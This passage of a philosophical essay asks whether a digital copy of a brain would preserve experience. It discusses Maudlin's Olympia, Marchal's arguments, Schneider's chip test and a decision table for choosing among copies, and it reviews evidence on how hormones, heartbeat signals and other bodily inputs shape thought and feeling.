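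A much simpler device can make the same movements. Maudlin's Olympia starts as a mechanical arm that carries a hose from left to right. The hose fills each trough that should end up full, and the arm knocks against a rod that opens the drain of each trough that should end up empty. The arm changes the troughs exactly as Klara did, but it would do the same whatever they contained. At most it computes a constant, so by the necessity claim it has no toothache.

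Maudlin now adds the missing ability to respond to other inputs. He puts a float in each trough, locked at the height the water should have when the arm arrives. A chain runs from each float to a block of wood, which holds a separate copy of Klara frozen in the state Klara would have reached by that step. As the arm passes, it unlocks the float. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays still. If not, the float moves and the chain pulls out the block, so that this copy of Klara takes over and the arm stops. Whatever is in the troughs, Olympia now does what the program prescribes.

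On the expected input, none of the copies moves, and the arm travels along the troughs just as it did before Maudlin attached them. Olympia is running the program, so the sufficiency claim implies that she has a toothache. The necessity claim implies that the arm alone has none. But the physical activity is the same in both cases, so the supervenience claim implies that the experience is the same too.

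Smaller changes make the contradiction clearer. Suppose someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each frozen copy, without touching them. The gears would now jam if the wooden block came out, so Olympia no longer runs the program and her toothache should be gone. Or suppose her chains slowly rust over many runs until they are too weak to pull out a block. On a computational theory, her toothache ends at that point, even though nobody pulls the chains.

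Maudlin argues that two machines can be engaged in the same physical activity even if they would respond differently to other inputs, which a computationalist might deny. He compares this to a pinball table from which someone removes a few pins that the ball never comes near. The ball takes the same path, and a physicist would explain its path in the same way. Removing the pins changes only what the ball would have done from a different start. He also imagines recording every neuron firing in someone's brain during two episodes. The recordings match exactly, but between the episodes someone cut a synapse that played no part in either. A computationalist has to allow that the person might have been conscious only the first time.

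### The filmed graph

Marchal had reached a similar result independently in 1988. He imagines a network of optical logic gates running through a dream, so it needs no inputs or outputs. The network is filmed, and when gates later fail, the film is projected onto it to supply the light signals they would have sent. More and more gates fail until the film supplies all the signals. The pattern of light is the same at every stage, even though the film computes nothing.

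An obvious objection is that the film, like Bishop's recordings, could not respond to any change. Marchal answers by adding Maudlin's idle devices, which would become active if something changed. In Rudnyi's (2017) online discussion *Maudlin's Computation and Consciousness*, Marchal explains that his own version puts less weight on this issue because he takes a computation to be a logical relation that needs no physical definition. He says that combining the two arguments lets one reduce the physical activity in a conscious machine as far as one likes, or to nothing in the case of a dream, while keeping the right responses to every possible change.

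### What has to go

Maudlin gives up computationalism, but his view is still compatible with much of Chalmers's position. He allows that a brain made of silicon chips, or even of water pipes, might be conscious, since pulses pass from part to part in the same pattern as in a living brain. He rejects only the further step from that causal pattern to the pattern of what would happen under other inputs. His Olympia argument therefore doesn't count against consciousness surviving in a patient whose neurons are each replaced by a chip.

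Marchal keeps computationalism but gives up the idea that experience depends on physical activity. He holds that a pain at a given time belongs to a type of computation, which exists in arithmetic whether or not any machine carries it out. This view is consistent, but it leaves unclear what building the doctor's machine achieves, since the computation exists anyway. Marchal's answer depends on the rest of his argument about the origin of physics.

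A less drastic way to reject Maudlin's supervenience claim is to hold that experience depends on how a physical system is disposed to behave as well as on what happens in it. IIT already has this feature, because parts that are inactive but could become active count toward a system's cause-effect structure. A supporter can accept that the thin pieces of metal make a difference to whatever experience Olympia's parts might have. The drawback is that disabling neurons that were going to stay silent anyway could change what a person feels. Campero and colleagues cite Colin Klein's observation that anesthesia presumably works by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active. That fits Maudlin's view better, but it is weak evidence, because a person whose idle neurons had stopped working would report nothing unusual on either view.

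Other critics deny that Olympia runs the program. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that in a real computation the input must be an active cause of what the machine does. The water in Olympia's troughs merely happens to be at the level for which Maudlin designed the arm's path, and does not steer the arm. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, similarly argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations.

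I think a functionalist's most promising answer is to deny that Olympia runs the program, but this needs careful wording. Brains contain many neurons that stay silent because no signal reaches them, and their silence affects what happens next. If running a program required every relevant part to be active, brains would fail too. A better condition is that the same mechanism must handle both the actual input and the alternatives. A silent neuron would have fired through the same membrane and synapses that now keep it quiet. In Olympia, an arm operates if the water is as expected, and an entirely separate machine takes over if it isn't.

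Chalmers's requirement of separate parts would not be enough without this condition. An engineer could build an Olympia neuron by neuron, giving each neuron a device that replays its recorded pulses and an idle chip that would take over if the signals differed from the recording. Every neuron would have its own counterpart, and the system would respond correctly to all other inputs. Yet as long as the signals matched the recording, no counterpart's pulses would influence another's.

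The serial emulation passes the revised test. When the processor updates neuron B, it reads the stored state of neuron A, and that state helps cause what it writes. If A's state had been different, the same circuits would have read it and written something else. In the small machine with eight rows of rules, seven rows are idle at any pulse, but the same circuits select whichever row is used. So Olympia gives a patient no reason to refuse a program that calculates each neuron's next state, only a reason to refuse a recording with emergency backup.

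Two objections to the serial program remain. One is the biological claim that links between neurons need living cells, which counts equally against replacing each neuron with a chip. The other is IIT's claim that the links need physical paths of their own. This counts only against the program, so a patient who gives it any weight should prefer a chip for each neuron, connected as the neurons were.

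## Could anyone find out which level is right?

A doctor who offers an artificial brain can get the level wrong in two ways. The copy may be too coarse to preserve behavior. If it leaves out dopamine, for example, the patient may move stiffly or fail to learn. Or the copy may preserve everything the patient does and would do, but lose some or all of the patient's experience.

Tests can reveal the first error if they run long enough and cover enough different situations. Suppose a copy responds wrongly in one situation out of a thousand, and the doctors try situations at random. Their chance of missing the fault is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, after a thousand trials, and about 5 percent after three thousand. Faults that appear only in a high fever or after ten years are harder to find, but someone could still observe them.

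The second error makes no such difference, because the patient's reports would be the same whether or not consciousness continued, as Schwitzgebel notes in *AI and Consciousness* (2026). *Falsification and consciousness* describes substitutions that leave the reports unchanged but alter the experience that a theory predicts. A behaviorally perfect silicon brain is such a substitution for any theory that ties experience to living tissue.

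The undetectable error is also worse for the patient. Nautilus' *You Won't Survive a Merger with AI* notes that if AI cannot be conscious, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness with a microchip would end a person's life as a conscious being.

### What the chip test can catch

In Schneider's chip test, doctors replace parts of a person's brain with chips, one at a time, and the person reports any loss of experience. The test is meant to detect a loss before all experience is gone. As Udell and Schwitzgebel describe it, the doctors temporarily suppress activity in one region while a chip does that region's work. Each chip must be smaller than the smallest region that any theory under consideration treats as the basis of consciousness. Otherwise a single replacement might remove all the person's experience at once, and the person could not notice the loss.

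In *Artificial You*, Schneider says that if careful checks by neuroscientists found no change in how the person's mental life felt, chips of that type might be the right material for consciousness. A machine built from them would still need a suitable design to be conscious, perhaps with counterparts of working memory and attention. A single failure might only mean that the chip was badly engineered, but if designers tried for ten years and every chip left a deficit, Schneider would count that as strong evidence that machines made of those materials are not conscious.

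That conclusion seems too strong. A person can report a deficit only if the chip has changed some signal that reaches the processes behind the report, so every deficit the test detects involves a failure to copy the region's function. Ten years of deficits would show that nobody could build a chip to do the region's work, but not that a chip which did the work perfectly would lack experience. The test could also raise a false alarm if a chip supported the experience but garbled the signals that normally lead people to report it.

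The chip test therefore detects only the first error, because a person's reports stay the same when the function does. It may detect that error early, since the person might notice that colors look flat before anyone else sees a change. Udell and Schwitzgebel see some value in this more modest use. An artificial brain installed in a single operation might behave normally while working very differently inside, for instance with much less feedback. Replacing the brain piece by piece might expose the difference.

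How much the test reveals depends on the size of the pieces. A chip that replaces a whole region has to exchange the right signals with its neighbors, but the test doesn't check what happens inside the chip. With a thousand smaller chips, the test would check the signals at a thousand boundaries, but the doctors would still learn nothing about levels finer than the chips.

### A thermometer for consciousness

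A doctor with the right theory of consciousness would not need the patient's reports. Schwitzgebel describes a strategy for developing such a theory. Tim Bayne, Nicholas Shea and Andy McKilliam base the strategy on Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer. Nobody could check the first thermometers against a better one. Scientists began with sensations of hot and cold, noticed that fluids expand when they feel warmer, and then used the fluids to correct the sensations. For example, lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water, and scientists could use the fluid to tell that this sensation is misleading.

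Consciousness researchers could similarly begin with human reports and look for other signs that go with them. Candidates include the ability to learn a link between two stimuli separated by a gap in time, and widespread brain activity about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. Researchers could use these signs to correct doubtful reports, then look for them in animals that cannot report. Schwitzgebel thinks this might work in the long run, but warns that applying a theory based on animals to machines would be a huge leap.

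The leap is especially hard to justify for a behaviorally perfect copy. It will learn the link between the two stimuli, because learning it is part of the behavior. Whether it shows the widespread activity depends on what we count as activity. The copy passes if signals spreading through the system are enough, but fails if the signals have to come from neurons. Researchers calibrate the measure on people and animals whose signals all come from neurons, so they can't use the calibration to decide which of the two to measure. The history of the thermometer is encouraging because the hand and the fluid sometimes gave different results, and scientists had other ways to find out which was right.

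### Marchal's bet

Marchal thinks nobody can know the substitution level, partly because surviving the operation would prove nothing to anyone else. He therefore calls saying yes to the doctor an "act of faith".

Marchal imagines a machine that scans a man in Brussels, without harming him, and builds a copy in Amsterdam. Before the scan, the man is certain that he will find himself in Brussels. The man who wakes in Amsterdam remembers this certainty and concludes that he was wrong. But he will never convince the man in Brussels, who is where he expected to be and sees only that someone in Amsterdam claims to have been him. Marchal concludes that no experiment of this kind could prove the hypothesis.

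A patient who wakes with an artificial brain is in a similar position. If she is conscious, she can reasonably claim to know that she is, but she cannot prove it to the next patient, because a copy with no experience would say the same thing. She also cannot be sure that her experience is the same as before, since the operation may have changed her memories to match. If the doctor chose a level that preserves no experience, there will be no conscious patient to discover the mistake.

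### What do the incompleteness theorems add?

Marchal's other reason comes from mathematical logic. He reports a consensus that if we are consistent machines, meaning that we never prove a contradiction, then we cannot know which machine we are.

He introduces the logic with a puzzle from Raymond Smullyan. On an island, every native is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. A native tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If the visitor believes the native is a knight, the remark is false, so the native is a knave and the visitor is wrong. A visitor whose beliefs are all correct will therefore never believe it, which makes the remark true and the native a knight. But a visitor who can follow this reasoning cannot also believe that all their own beliefs are correct, because they would then conclude that the native is a knight, and that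 belief would be false.

Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent machine that can prove enough arithmetic is similarly limited. It cannot prove every true statement of arithmetic, and it cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose you are machine number *e*. If you knew that, and also knew that everything you prove is true, you could conclude that machine *e* is consistent. But machine *e* cannot prove its own consistency, so you cannot know both things.

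In 1961, J. R. Lucas used Gödel's work to argue that the mind is not a machine. In the basic version Schwarz gives in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, there is a true statement that a machine equivalent to my mind could not prove, yet I can see that it is true by following Gödel's reasoning. Paul Benacerraf objected that this assumes I could know which machine I am. Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, agrees and draws a more limited conclusion. If an idealized version of me is machine *e*, I cannot prove with mathematical certainty that I am *e*, but I may have very good inductive evidence for it.

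Later results make the trade-off more precise. *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander, 2013) discusses T. J. Carlson's proof that an idealized machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, without knowing which code. This is close in form to Marchal's claim that a level exists but nobody can identify it. However, *A machine that knows its own code* (2013) shows that a machine can know which code it has if it does not know that it is truthful.

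Very little of this applies to the operation. The theorems limit what a machine can prove about itself, but the doctor studies someone else and uses scans and experiments rather than proofs. No sensible patient claims to know that all her beliefs are true, and without that claim, the theorems don't rule out her learning her own code.

More importantly, knowing the code of a brain is different from knowing the right level. Suppose the doctor gives the patient two complete and accurate programs of her brain, one describing its neurons and the other its molecules. She would then know which machine she is at each level, but not whether running the first program would preserve her experience. She could also be sure that neurons are the right level without knowing how her own are connected. The argument that nobody can know the level therefore depends on the fact that reports would be the same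 either way, and Gödel's theorems add almost nothing to it.

### From the doctor to the laws of physics

Marchal draws out the consequences of his hypothesis in eight steps. If a copy at the right level preserves experience, it makes no difference to the traveler whether the machine builds the copy at once or a year later. If the machine builds one copy in Washington and one in Moscow, each will find itself in a single city, and Marchal thinks the traveler should give each city a probability of one-half beforehand. A critic can object that the traveler already knows everything that will happen, so it is unclear what he could be uncertain about. A virtual Washington would seem just like the real one for as long as the simulation was detailed enough. Marchal then imagines a program, the "universal dovetailer", that generates every possible program and runs them all a little at a time. If it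 could run forever in our universe, it would pass through the traveler's present state infinitely often, so a traveler about to drop a pen would have to take all those computations into account to predict what he will see. This step is also open to dispute, because predictions require some way of weighting infinitely many computations, and the eight steps do not supply one. Finally, Marchal uses the filmed graph to argue that the computations need no physical universe to run them, so the laws of physics must follow from arithmetic. This step is the most contested, because it requires experience to exist without any physical process.

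In *The Amoeba's Secret*, Marchal allows that a convinced materialist may take the argument as a refutation of the hypothesis that we are digital machines. He also thinks the hypothesis can be tested by comparing the physics derived from it with quantum mechanics, and a 2013 seminar abstract from IRIDIA, his laboratory in Brussels, calls it "partially tested". Even if the hypothesis passed every such test, that would support only the claim that some level exists, and would not help the doctor choose one.

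In an online discussion, one critic called the derivation viciously circular because Marchal starts with a brain and a physical machine that can take over its computations, then claims to recover the physical world from computations. Marchal answers this in the last two steps, where he supposes for the sake of argument that there is a physical universe, then tries to show that it explains nothing. One can legitimately assume something in order to show that it is unnecessary. But his answer then depends entirely on the eighth step, because if computations do need a physical machine, he has assumed matter without explaining it.

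The same critic asked what "functional substitution" means, a question that matters more to a patient. In Marchal's first step, the copy is correct "by definition of comp". But we can't judge whether a copy is functionally correct until we know which functions count. If being alive is one of the brain's functions, no silicon copy is correct, but if only behavior counts, a lookup table might be correct.

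Marchal's definition partly answers the question. Once someone specifies a level, a copy is functionally correct if its parts at that level follow the same rules as the original parts, and a digital machine can follow those rules. The definition doesn't identify the right level, and Marchal assumes that the doctor has bet correctly. He can assume this because he is asking what would follow if the hypothesis were true, but the patient has to decide without that assumption.

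### Choosing a copy

Suppose a woman with a fatal brain disease can choose among three digital copies of her brain, all of which would preserve her behavior. The first replaces blocks of a thousand neurons with devices that match the signals at the edge of each block. The second has a chip for every neuron, and the third tracks individual molecules. Finer copies cost more to run, so her savings would pay for 40 years of the first, 25 of the second or 15 of the third.

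She is 30 percent confident that blocks are fine enough. She gives 35 percent to the view that the copy must go down to neurons but no further, 15 percent to the view that it must go down to molecules, and 20 percent to the view that no digital copy would preserve her experience. Any copy at least as fine as the required level would preserve it, so she finds the chance that a given copy would work by adding the percentages for its level and all coarser levels.

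| Copy | Chance that experience survives | Years it would run | Expected years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.30 | 40 | 12 |
| Neurons | 0.65 | 25 | 16.25 |
| Molecules | 0.80 | 15 | 12 |

If she cares only about years of experience, and equally about each, she should choose the neuron copy. Someone who could expect more than 16.25 years with their own brain should refuse all three. The result is sensitive to her opinions, though. If she moved 20 percentage points of probability from neurons to blocks, the cheapest copy would offer 20 expected years and become the best choice.

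Reports from earlier patients cannot help her improve these estimates. A report is evidence of experience only if it is more likely when experience is present than when it is absent. People with block copies would praise them in either case, so a thousand enthusiastic reviews should still leave her 30 percent confident. She also has to consider outcomes that the table omits, such as a copy having experiences quite different from the original's. Years of pain that it never reported would be worse than no experience at all.

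Her calculation assumes that each finer copy preserves everything the coarser ones do. To put this exactly, let *x* be the brain's complete physical state, π₁(*x*) its coarse description and π₂(*x*) its finer one. The finer description includes the coarser if there is a rule *g* such that

π₁(*x*) = *g*(π₂(*x*))

for every *x*. In the pulse counter, for example, we can work out which units are on from their voltages. A copy that always matches the original at the finer level must then match it at the coarser level too. So if the coarser level is enough to preserve experience, the finer one is as well, and the extra detail cannot reduce the patient's chances.

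Without such a rule, a more detailed copy may be worse. A model that represents every ion channel but omits dopamine is in one way more detailed than a model with simple neurons and realistic dopamine levels, but nobody could work out the dopamine levels from the ion-channel model. Tests would probably expose the omission, because dopamine affects behavior.

Other omissions could go undetected. Suppose the molecular copy is a program on a single processor, while the neuron copy is a network of chips connected as the neurons were. The patient thinks there is a 20 percent chance that experience requires those physical connections, whichever level is right. The molecular copy's chance of preserving her experience then falls from 0.80 to 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64, slightly below the network's 0.65. Choosing the molecular copy would also mean giving up ten years of running time.

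## What do hormones and nerve signals from the body contribute to thought and experience?

All three copies offered to the woman with the brain disease replace only her brain. Chalmers's surgeons also leave the body in place and connect it to the new brain through transducers. This works only if the transducers carry everything from the body that matters. Hormones, sugar, heat and immune molecules reach the brain through the blood, so a device connected only to nerves would receive none of them.

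A signal from the body could matter to experience in three ways. It changes experience if turning it up or down alters what the person thinks or feels. It sustains experience if experience would stop without it. It is part of experience if it belongs to the physical process that makes up the experience.

Removing something rarely shows whether it sustains an experience or is part of it. The pulse counter stops if someone removes either its battery or unit A. Unit A is part of the circuit whose states do the counting and the battery isn't, but an experimenter who could only remove parts and watch the output would see the same result in both cases.

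### Routes and time scales

The heart's signals are among the fastest. Each beat stretches the walls of the heart and the large arteries, which makes receptors in those walls fire. In *The neural monitoring of visceral inputs, rather than attention*, Tallon-Baudry, Campana and colleagues (2017) trace the likely route of these signals to the cortex. The vagus and glossopharyngeal nerves carry them to a cluster of cells in the brainstem, which passes them to the thalamus, deep in the brain, which relays them to several areas of the cortex. Other signals travel up the spinal cord, and the skin over the heart may also contribute. In slices of rodent brain, changes in blood pressure directly alter the firing of nearby neurons.

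Cortisol takes longer, with its level in the blood usually peaking 20 to 30 minutes after stress begins. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, signals to the pituitary gland, which releases a hormone into the blood. The adrenal glands, above the kidneys, respond by releasing cortisol. *Forgetting Unwanted Memories* describes how cortisol and related hormones then cross from the blood into the brain and bind to two types of receptor. One type occurs in most brain regions, and the other mainly in regions important for memory and emotion, such as the hippocampus and amygdala. If half of the extra cortisol disappears every hour, an eighth is left after three hours. Some effects last longer, because cortisol also changes gene activity.

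The time scales of the main channels differ enormously. These are rough textbook values.

| What reaches the brain | Main route | Time before it has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat and blood pressure | Vagus and glossopharyngeal nerves | Under a second |
| Touch, pain and limb position | Spinal cord | Under a second, or a little more for slow pain |
| Oxygen | Blood | Seconds |
| Glucose | Blood | Minutes |
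| Insulin | Blood | Minutes, mostly by lowering glucose |
| Cortisol | Blood | Minutes to hours |
| Body temperature | Blood, and nerves from the skin | Minutes to hours |
| Immune signals | Blood and vagus nerve | Hours |
| Sex hormones | Blood | Minutes to days |
| Thyroid hormone | Blood | Days to weeks |

The brain also sends commands to the body, and their effects change the signals it receives. When a person stands up, blood sinks toward the legs and the pressure in the neck arteries drops, so pressure sensors there fire less often. Within seconds the brainstem speeds up the heart and narrows the blood vessels, the pressure recovers, and the sensors fire faster again. A substitute brain would therefore need to send the right commands to the heart and glands as well as to the muscles, because a wrong command would soon distort its own input.

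### Cortisol and memory

Researchers have tested cortisol's effect on memory by raising and lowering its level. Rats and mice do worse on a memory test if they receive glucocorticoids, the family of hormones that includes cortisol, shortly beforehand. According to *Glucocorticoid-induced enhancement of extinction*, the impairment comes on quickly, apparently without any change in gene activity, and disappears when the hormone returns to its usual level. The animals still have the memory but are temporarily worse at retrieving it.

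Too little of the hormone can also impair recall. In *Pre-test metyrapone impairs memory recall in fear conditioning tasks*, animals received a drug that blocks glucocorticoid production before they encountered a signal they had learned to fear. They froze less than untreated animals, but showed the fear again in a later test without the drug. *A systematic review of the pharmacological modulation of autobiographical memory specificity* reports that extra cortisol just after learning commonly helps people recall the emotional parts later, but impairs recall when given just before they try to remember. The review suggests both effects may be strongest at medium doses.

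The same dose of cortisol can have opposite effects on memory in different people. In *Effects of cortisol on memory retrieval in patients with PTSD*, Wingenfeld describes an experiment in which 65 healthy people and 44 people with post-traumatic stress disorder took memory tests after cortisol and after a placebo. Cortisol made retrieval worse in the healthy group and better in the patients.

These experiments show that the body affects thought, at least by changing which memories come to mind. They measured recall, not how anything felt to the participants. They give no reason to think that cortisol sustains consciousness, since the participants were awake and answering questions at every dose.

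A substitute brain would therefore need cortisol as one of its inputs. Given Wingenfeld's result, the builder would also have to copy how the particular brain being replaced responds to cortisol, because the average response in healthy people might be in the opposite direction.

A sensor that measured only cortisol would miss other parts of stress. When people practice recalling some items on a list, related items become harder to recall. *Forgetting Unwanted Memories* cites experiments in which stress that raised cortisol eliminated this effect, while cortisol taken by mouth did not. Stress also raises adrenaline, speeds up the heart and makes people worry.

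### Blood sugar, hormones and heat

Low blood sugar has more drastic effects. Researchers study it by giving volunteers insulin and adjusting a glucose drip until their blood sugar settles at a chosen level. A normal level before breakfast is around 5 millimoles per liter. Below about 3, people typically become slower and make more mistakes, and many feel shaky, anxious or irritable. If the level falls much further, they become confused and eventually lose consciousness.

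Glucose changes experience when it is somewhat low, and it sustains experience in that people pass out without enough of it. The obvious explanation is that neurons need fuel, which would make glucose like the counter's battery. But someone who agrees with Seth that consciousness is tied to the way living cells keep themselves going could say that burning the fuel is part of the conscious process. Both views predict that people faint when their blood sugar is too low.

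A digital brain would presumably run on electricity. Unless its designers built in a response to glucose, its owner would stay clear-headed when low blood sugar would have confused the original brain. That would be a departure from the original's organization. Few patients would object to it, but they might if they also lost the hunger and shakiness that warn them to eat.

Thyroid hormone and body temperature show a similar pattern. A moderate lack of thyroid hormone makes people tired, low in mood and slow to think, and an extreme lack can put them in a coma. Being slightly cold is unpleasant, and severe hypothermia causes unconsciousness. Immune signals cause much of the weariness and loss of interest that come with flu, though people with flu usually stay fully conscious. Losing consciousness in the extreme cases does not show whether what was missing was part of experience or only kept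 the brain working.

### Does the response to a heartbeat affect what people see?

Each heartbeat produces a small response in the brain. To measure it, researchers record brain activity over many heartbeats, align the recordings to the beats and average them. Activity unrelated to the heart tends to cancel out. With 400 beats, random noise shrinks by a factor of √400, or 20, and the response to the heartbeat remains. The heart's electrical signal also reaches the sensors on the head, so researchers have to separate it from the brain's response.

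Tallon-Baudry and her colleagues think this response has a special role in consciousness. A person who reports "I have seen the stimulus" has to process the stimulus, but there must also be an "I" who sees it. They propose that the brain's monitoring of the heart and gut provides a stable frame of reference for the organism, from which a first-person point of view can develop. This doesn't require people to feel their heartbeats. Of the proposals considered here, this one comes closest to making signals from the body part of experience.

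Hyeong-Dong Park and others in the group tested the idea in 2014. They showed people a striped pattern so faint that they saw it on only some trials. The brain's response to heartbeats before the pattern appeared was larger on trials when people went on to see it. Tallon-Baudry and colleagues report that differences in this response accounted for 5 to 10 percentage points in the detection rate. In an earlier experiment with similar patterns, directing people's attention to the right place had made a difference of 9 points.

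A higher rate of detection can mean that people see better or that they say yes more readily. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Let *H* be the proportion of stimuli a person detects, *F* the proportion of blank trials on which they wrongly report one, and *z* the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, and the criterion, *c*, are then

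*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *c* means a person is more reluctant to say yes. Suppose someone detects 50 percent of stimuli and gives false alarms on 10 percent of blank trials.

| Detected | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| 40% | 6.2% | 1.28 | 0.90 |

In the second row, the person tells stimuli from blanks better than before. In the third row, the person tells them apart just as well as before but detects fewer stimuli because they have become more cautious. In Park's experiment, sensitivity was about 8 percent higher when responses to heartbeats were larger, and the criterion did not change.

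An experiment on touch gave nearly the reverse result. In *Heart–brain interactions shape somatosensory perception and evoked potentials*, Al, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2020) gave 37 people weak electrical pulses to a finger, at a strength they felt about half the time. People were *less* likely to report a pulse when their brain had just responded more strongly to a heartbeat. They could still tell pulses from no pulses equally well (their sensitivity was unchanged), but they needed stronger evidence before reporting one (their criterion was higher).

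Tallon-Baudry and colleagues considered whether their participants' attention had sometimes shifted from the screen to their own bodies. They rejected this explanation because such a shift should produce larger responses to heartbeats and more missed patterns, whereas they found fewer misses when the responses were larger. Al and colleagues found more misses with larger responses, and they think attention to the body is the likely reason. The two experiments tested different senses, used different recording methods and involved different brain areas, so both explanations could be right. But anyone who takes the response to heartbeats as a measure of the "I" has to explain why a larger response should help people see but make them less likely to say that they feel something.

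Later findings are mixed. *Neural and Cardiac Contributions to Perceptual Suppression During Cycling* tested people at rest and on an exercise bike. The response did not significantly predict when they would see a target that tends to vanish from awareness. Braun, Shareef-Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Neural sensitivity to the heartbeat is modulated by fluctuations in affective arousal*, let 51 adults daydream and found that the response varied with how aroused they said they felt. In Tallon-Baudry's studies of daydreaming, however, it varied with how much a thought concerned the thinker, not with the thought's emotional content. Steinfath, Azanova and colleagues (2026), in *Heartbeat‐Evoked Responses in M/EEG*, conclude that results vary widely, partly because laboratories process their recordings differently.

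Even if Park's result is sound, it does not show that the heart contributed anything on the trials when people saw the pattern. Heart rate, blood pressure and breathing were the same whether or not people saw it, and only the brain's response to heartbeats differed. Tallon-Baudry and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that a third factor, such as a neuromodulator, might affect both vision and the response to heartbeats. A substitute that received the same heartbeats and responded as the old brain did would reproduce the whole effect.

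The timing of a stimulus within the heartbeat gives better evidence that the heart itself affects perception. Al and colleagues' participants felt 52.4 percent of pulses that came while the heart was relaxing and refilling, and 49.5 percent of those that came while it was contracting. Here, their sensitivity changed but their criterion for reporting a pulse did not. *The Mind From Within* describes experiments in which people had more trouble seeing stimuli that flashed in time with their heartbeats. The effect disappeared in patients with damage to the front of the insula, a fold of cortex that receives signals from the internal organs.

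Those patients could still see, so the evidence suggests that the signal behind the timing effect changes what people perceive but does not sustain their vision. The change is also small and does not appear in every task. *No cardiac phase bias for threat-related distance perception under naturalistic conditions* found that the phase of the heartbeat had no effect on how near threatening animals seemed in virtual reality.

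### Emotion without signals from below the neck

In 1884, William James argued that when we see a bear, we tremble and our heart pounds before we feel afraid, and that our feeling of these bodily changes *is* the emotion. We usually think the fear comes first and makes us tremble. If James was right, bodily signals are close to being part of fear itself, and people who lose these signals should lose much of their fear.

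Spinal injuries seem to offer a test of James's view. In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann, who had a spinal injury himself, interviewed 25 men with such injuries. Many told him that their anger and fear had weakened, especially if the injury was high on the spine and so cut off more of the body. Some described acting angry without feeling the heat of it. James would predict this, but the men were comparing their current feelings with memories from before the injury, often years earlier. They were also older, and their lives had changed in many other ways.

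Later work has not settled the matter. *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation* describes the results from patients with spinal injuries as mixed, with some studies finding no clear change. In one of the more recent studies that did find a change, Pistoia and colleagues compared healthy people with people who had no sensation or movement below their injury. According to Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016), in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, the injured group had difficulty judging their own emotional response to frightening and angry scenes but recognized emotions in other people's faces normally.

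That suggests the body affects how people experience or assess their own emotions, rather than their understanding of emotions in general. But "difficulty judging" is ambiguous. The patients might have felt less fear, or they might have felt as much as anyone but lost one of the cues people use to rate it, such as the feeling of their heart racing.

A spinal injury also leaves many signals intact. The vagus nerve runs outside the spinal cord, so it still carries much of the information from the heart and gut to the brain. The face still flushes and frowns, and adrenaline and cortisol still travel in the blood. If a patient feels as much fear as before, James can attribute the fear to these remaining signals. If the patient feels less, the missing signals may have been part of the fear or may only have strengthened it. People with complete injuries high in the neck can be awake, alert and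 talking, so signals from below the neck are not necessary for being conscious at all.

### Commands that never arrive

In pure autonomic failure, people gradually lose the nerves that control the heart and blood vessels. The disease affects between one and nine people per million in Europe, according to *Relationships Between Cardiovascular Autonomic Profile and Work Ability*. Its most characteristic symptom is fainting when standing up. *Pure Autonomic Failure* describes a 68-year-old man in Nepal who for three years had been losing consciousness when he stood up, usually for less than a minute, and recovering completely each time.

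In this case, we can say how the brain's commands to the body sustain consciousness. The man's blood vessels don't narrow when he stands, so too little blood reaches his brain and he faints. When he falls or lies down, blood flows back to his brain and he wakes, although his nerves are still damaged. The commands therefore support his consciousness by keeping up the blood supply, and nothing in the case suggests that they are part of consciousness itself. A digital brain with its own power supply would not faint, though the man's legs and eyes would still need blood.

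Locked-in syndrome blocks a different set of commands, those from the brain to the muscles, usually because a stroke at the front of the brainstem has cut the pathways that carry them. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi notes that these patients are fully conscious even though they can only move their eyes upward. He infers that activity in these pathways does not itself contribute to experience. People also dream while their muscles are paralyzed, which supports the same conclusion.

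Locked-in patients are good evidence that consciousness does not require movement or the feedback that movement produces. Their brains still receive signals from their bodies, though. The stroke often spares the pathways that carry sensation to the brain, so many patients can still feel touch and pain. Their hearts beat, their stomachs contract, and their blood carries the usual hormones. Tallon-Baudry and colleagues argue that if people stay conscious without any feedback from their limbs, the bodily signals behind the first-person point of view must come from somewhere else, and the internal organs are a good candidate.

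No patient has lost every signal from the heart and gut while keeping a working brain, because the signals travel by too many routes. Cutting the vagus nerve leaves the spinal routes intact, and it blocks the nerve's commands to the organs as well as its signals to the brain.

### Cortex cut off from everything but blood

Surgeons sometimes isolate a large part of the cortex. In a hemispherotomy, an operation for children with severe epilepsy, they cut the connections between a diseased hemisphere and the rest of the brain. The hemisphere stays in the skull with its blood supply but can no longer exchange signals with the body, the brainstem, the thalamus or the other hemisphere, although some patients keep a connection for smell. The children rely on the hemisphere that is still connected, and many do well.

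Researchers cannot question the disconnected hemisphere to find out whether it is conscious. In 2020, Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini raised the possibility that such tissue is an "island of awareness", with experiences, perhaps like dreams, that no one outside could detect. The hemisphere is a better candidate than a clump of neurons grown in a dish, because it developed in a living child and spent years receiving signals from the child's eyes, ears and body.

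If there were such an island, it would show that cortex can support experience without any current nerve signals from the body. Brain scans offer some support for the idea. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, found that the isolated hemisphere kept organized networks of activity, but a computer classifier matched its pattern to that of patients with minimal consciousness. A later study with more patients also found preserved networks, including one that is active when healthy people daydream. But these networks can persist in deep sleep, under anesthesia and in coma, so their presence doesn't show that the hemisphere is conscious.

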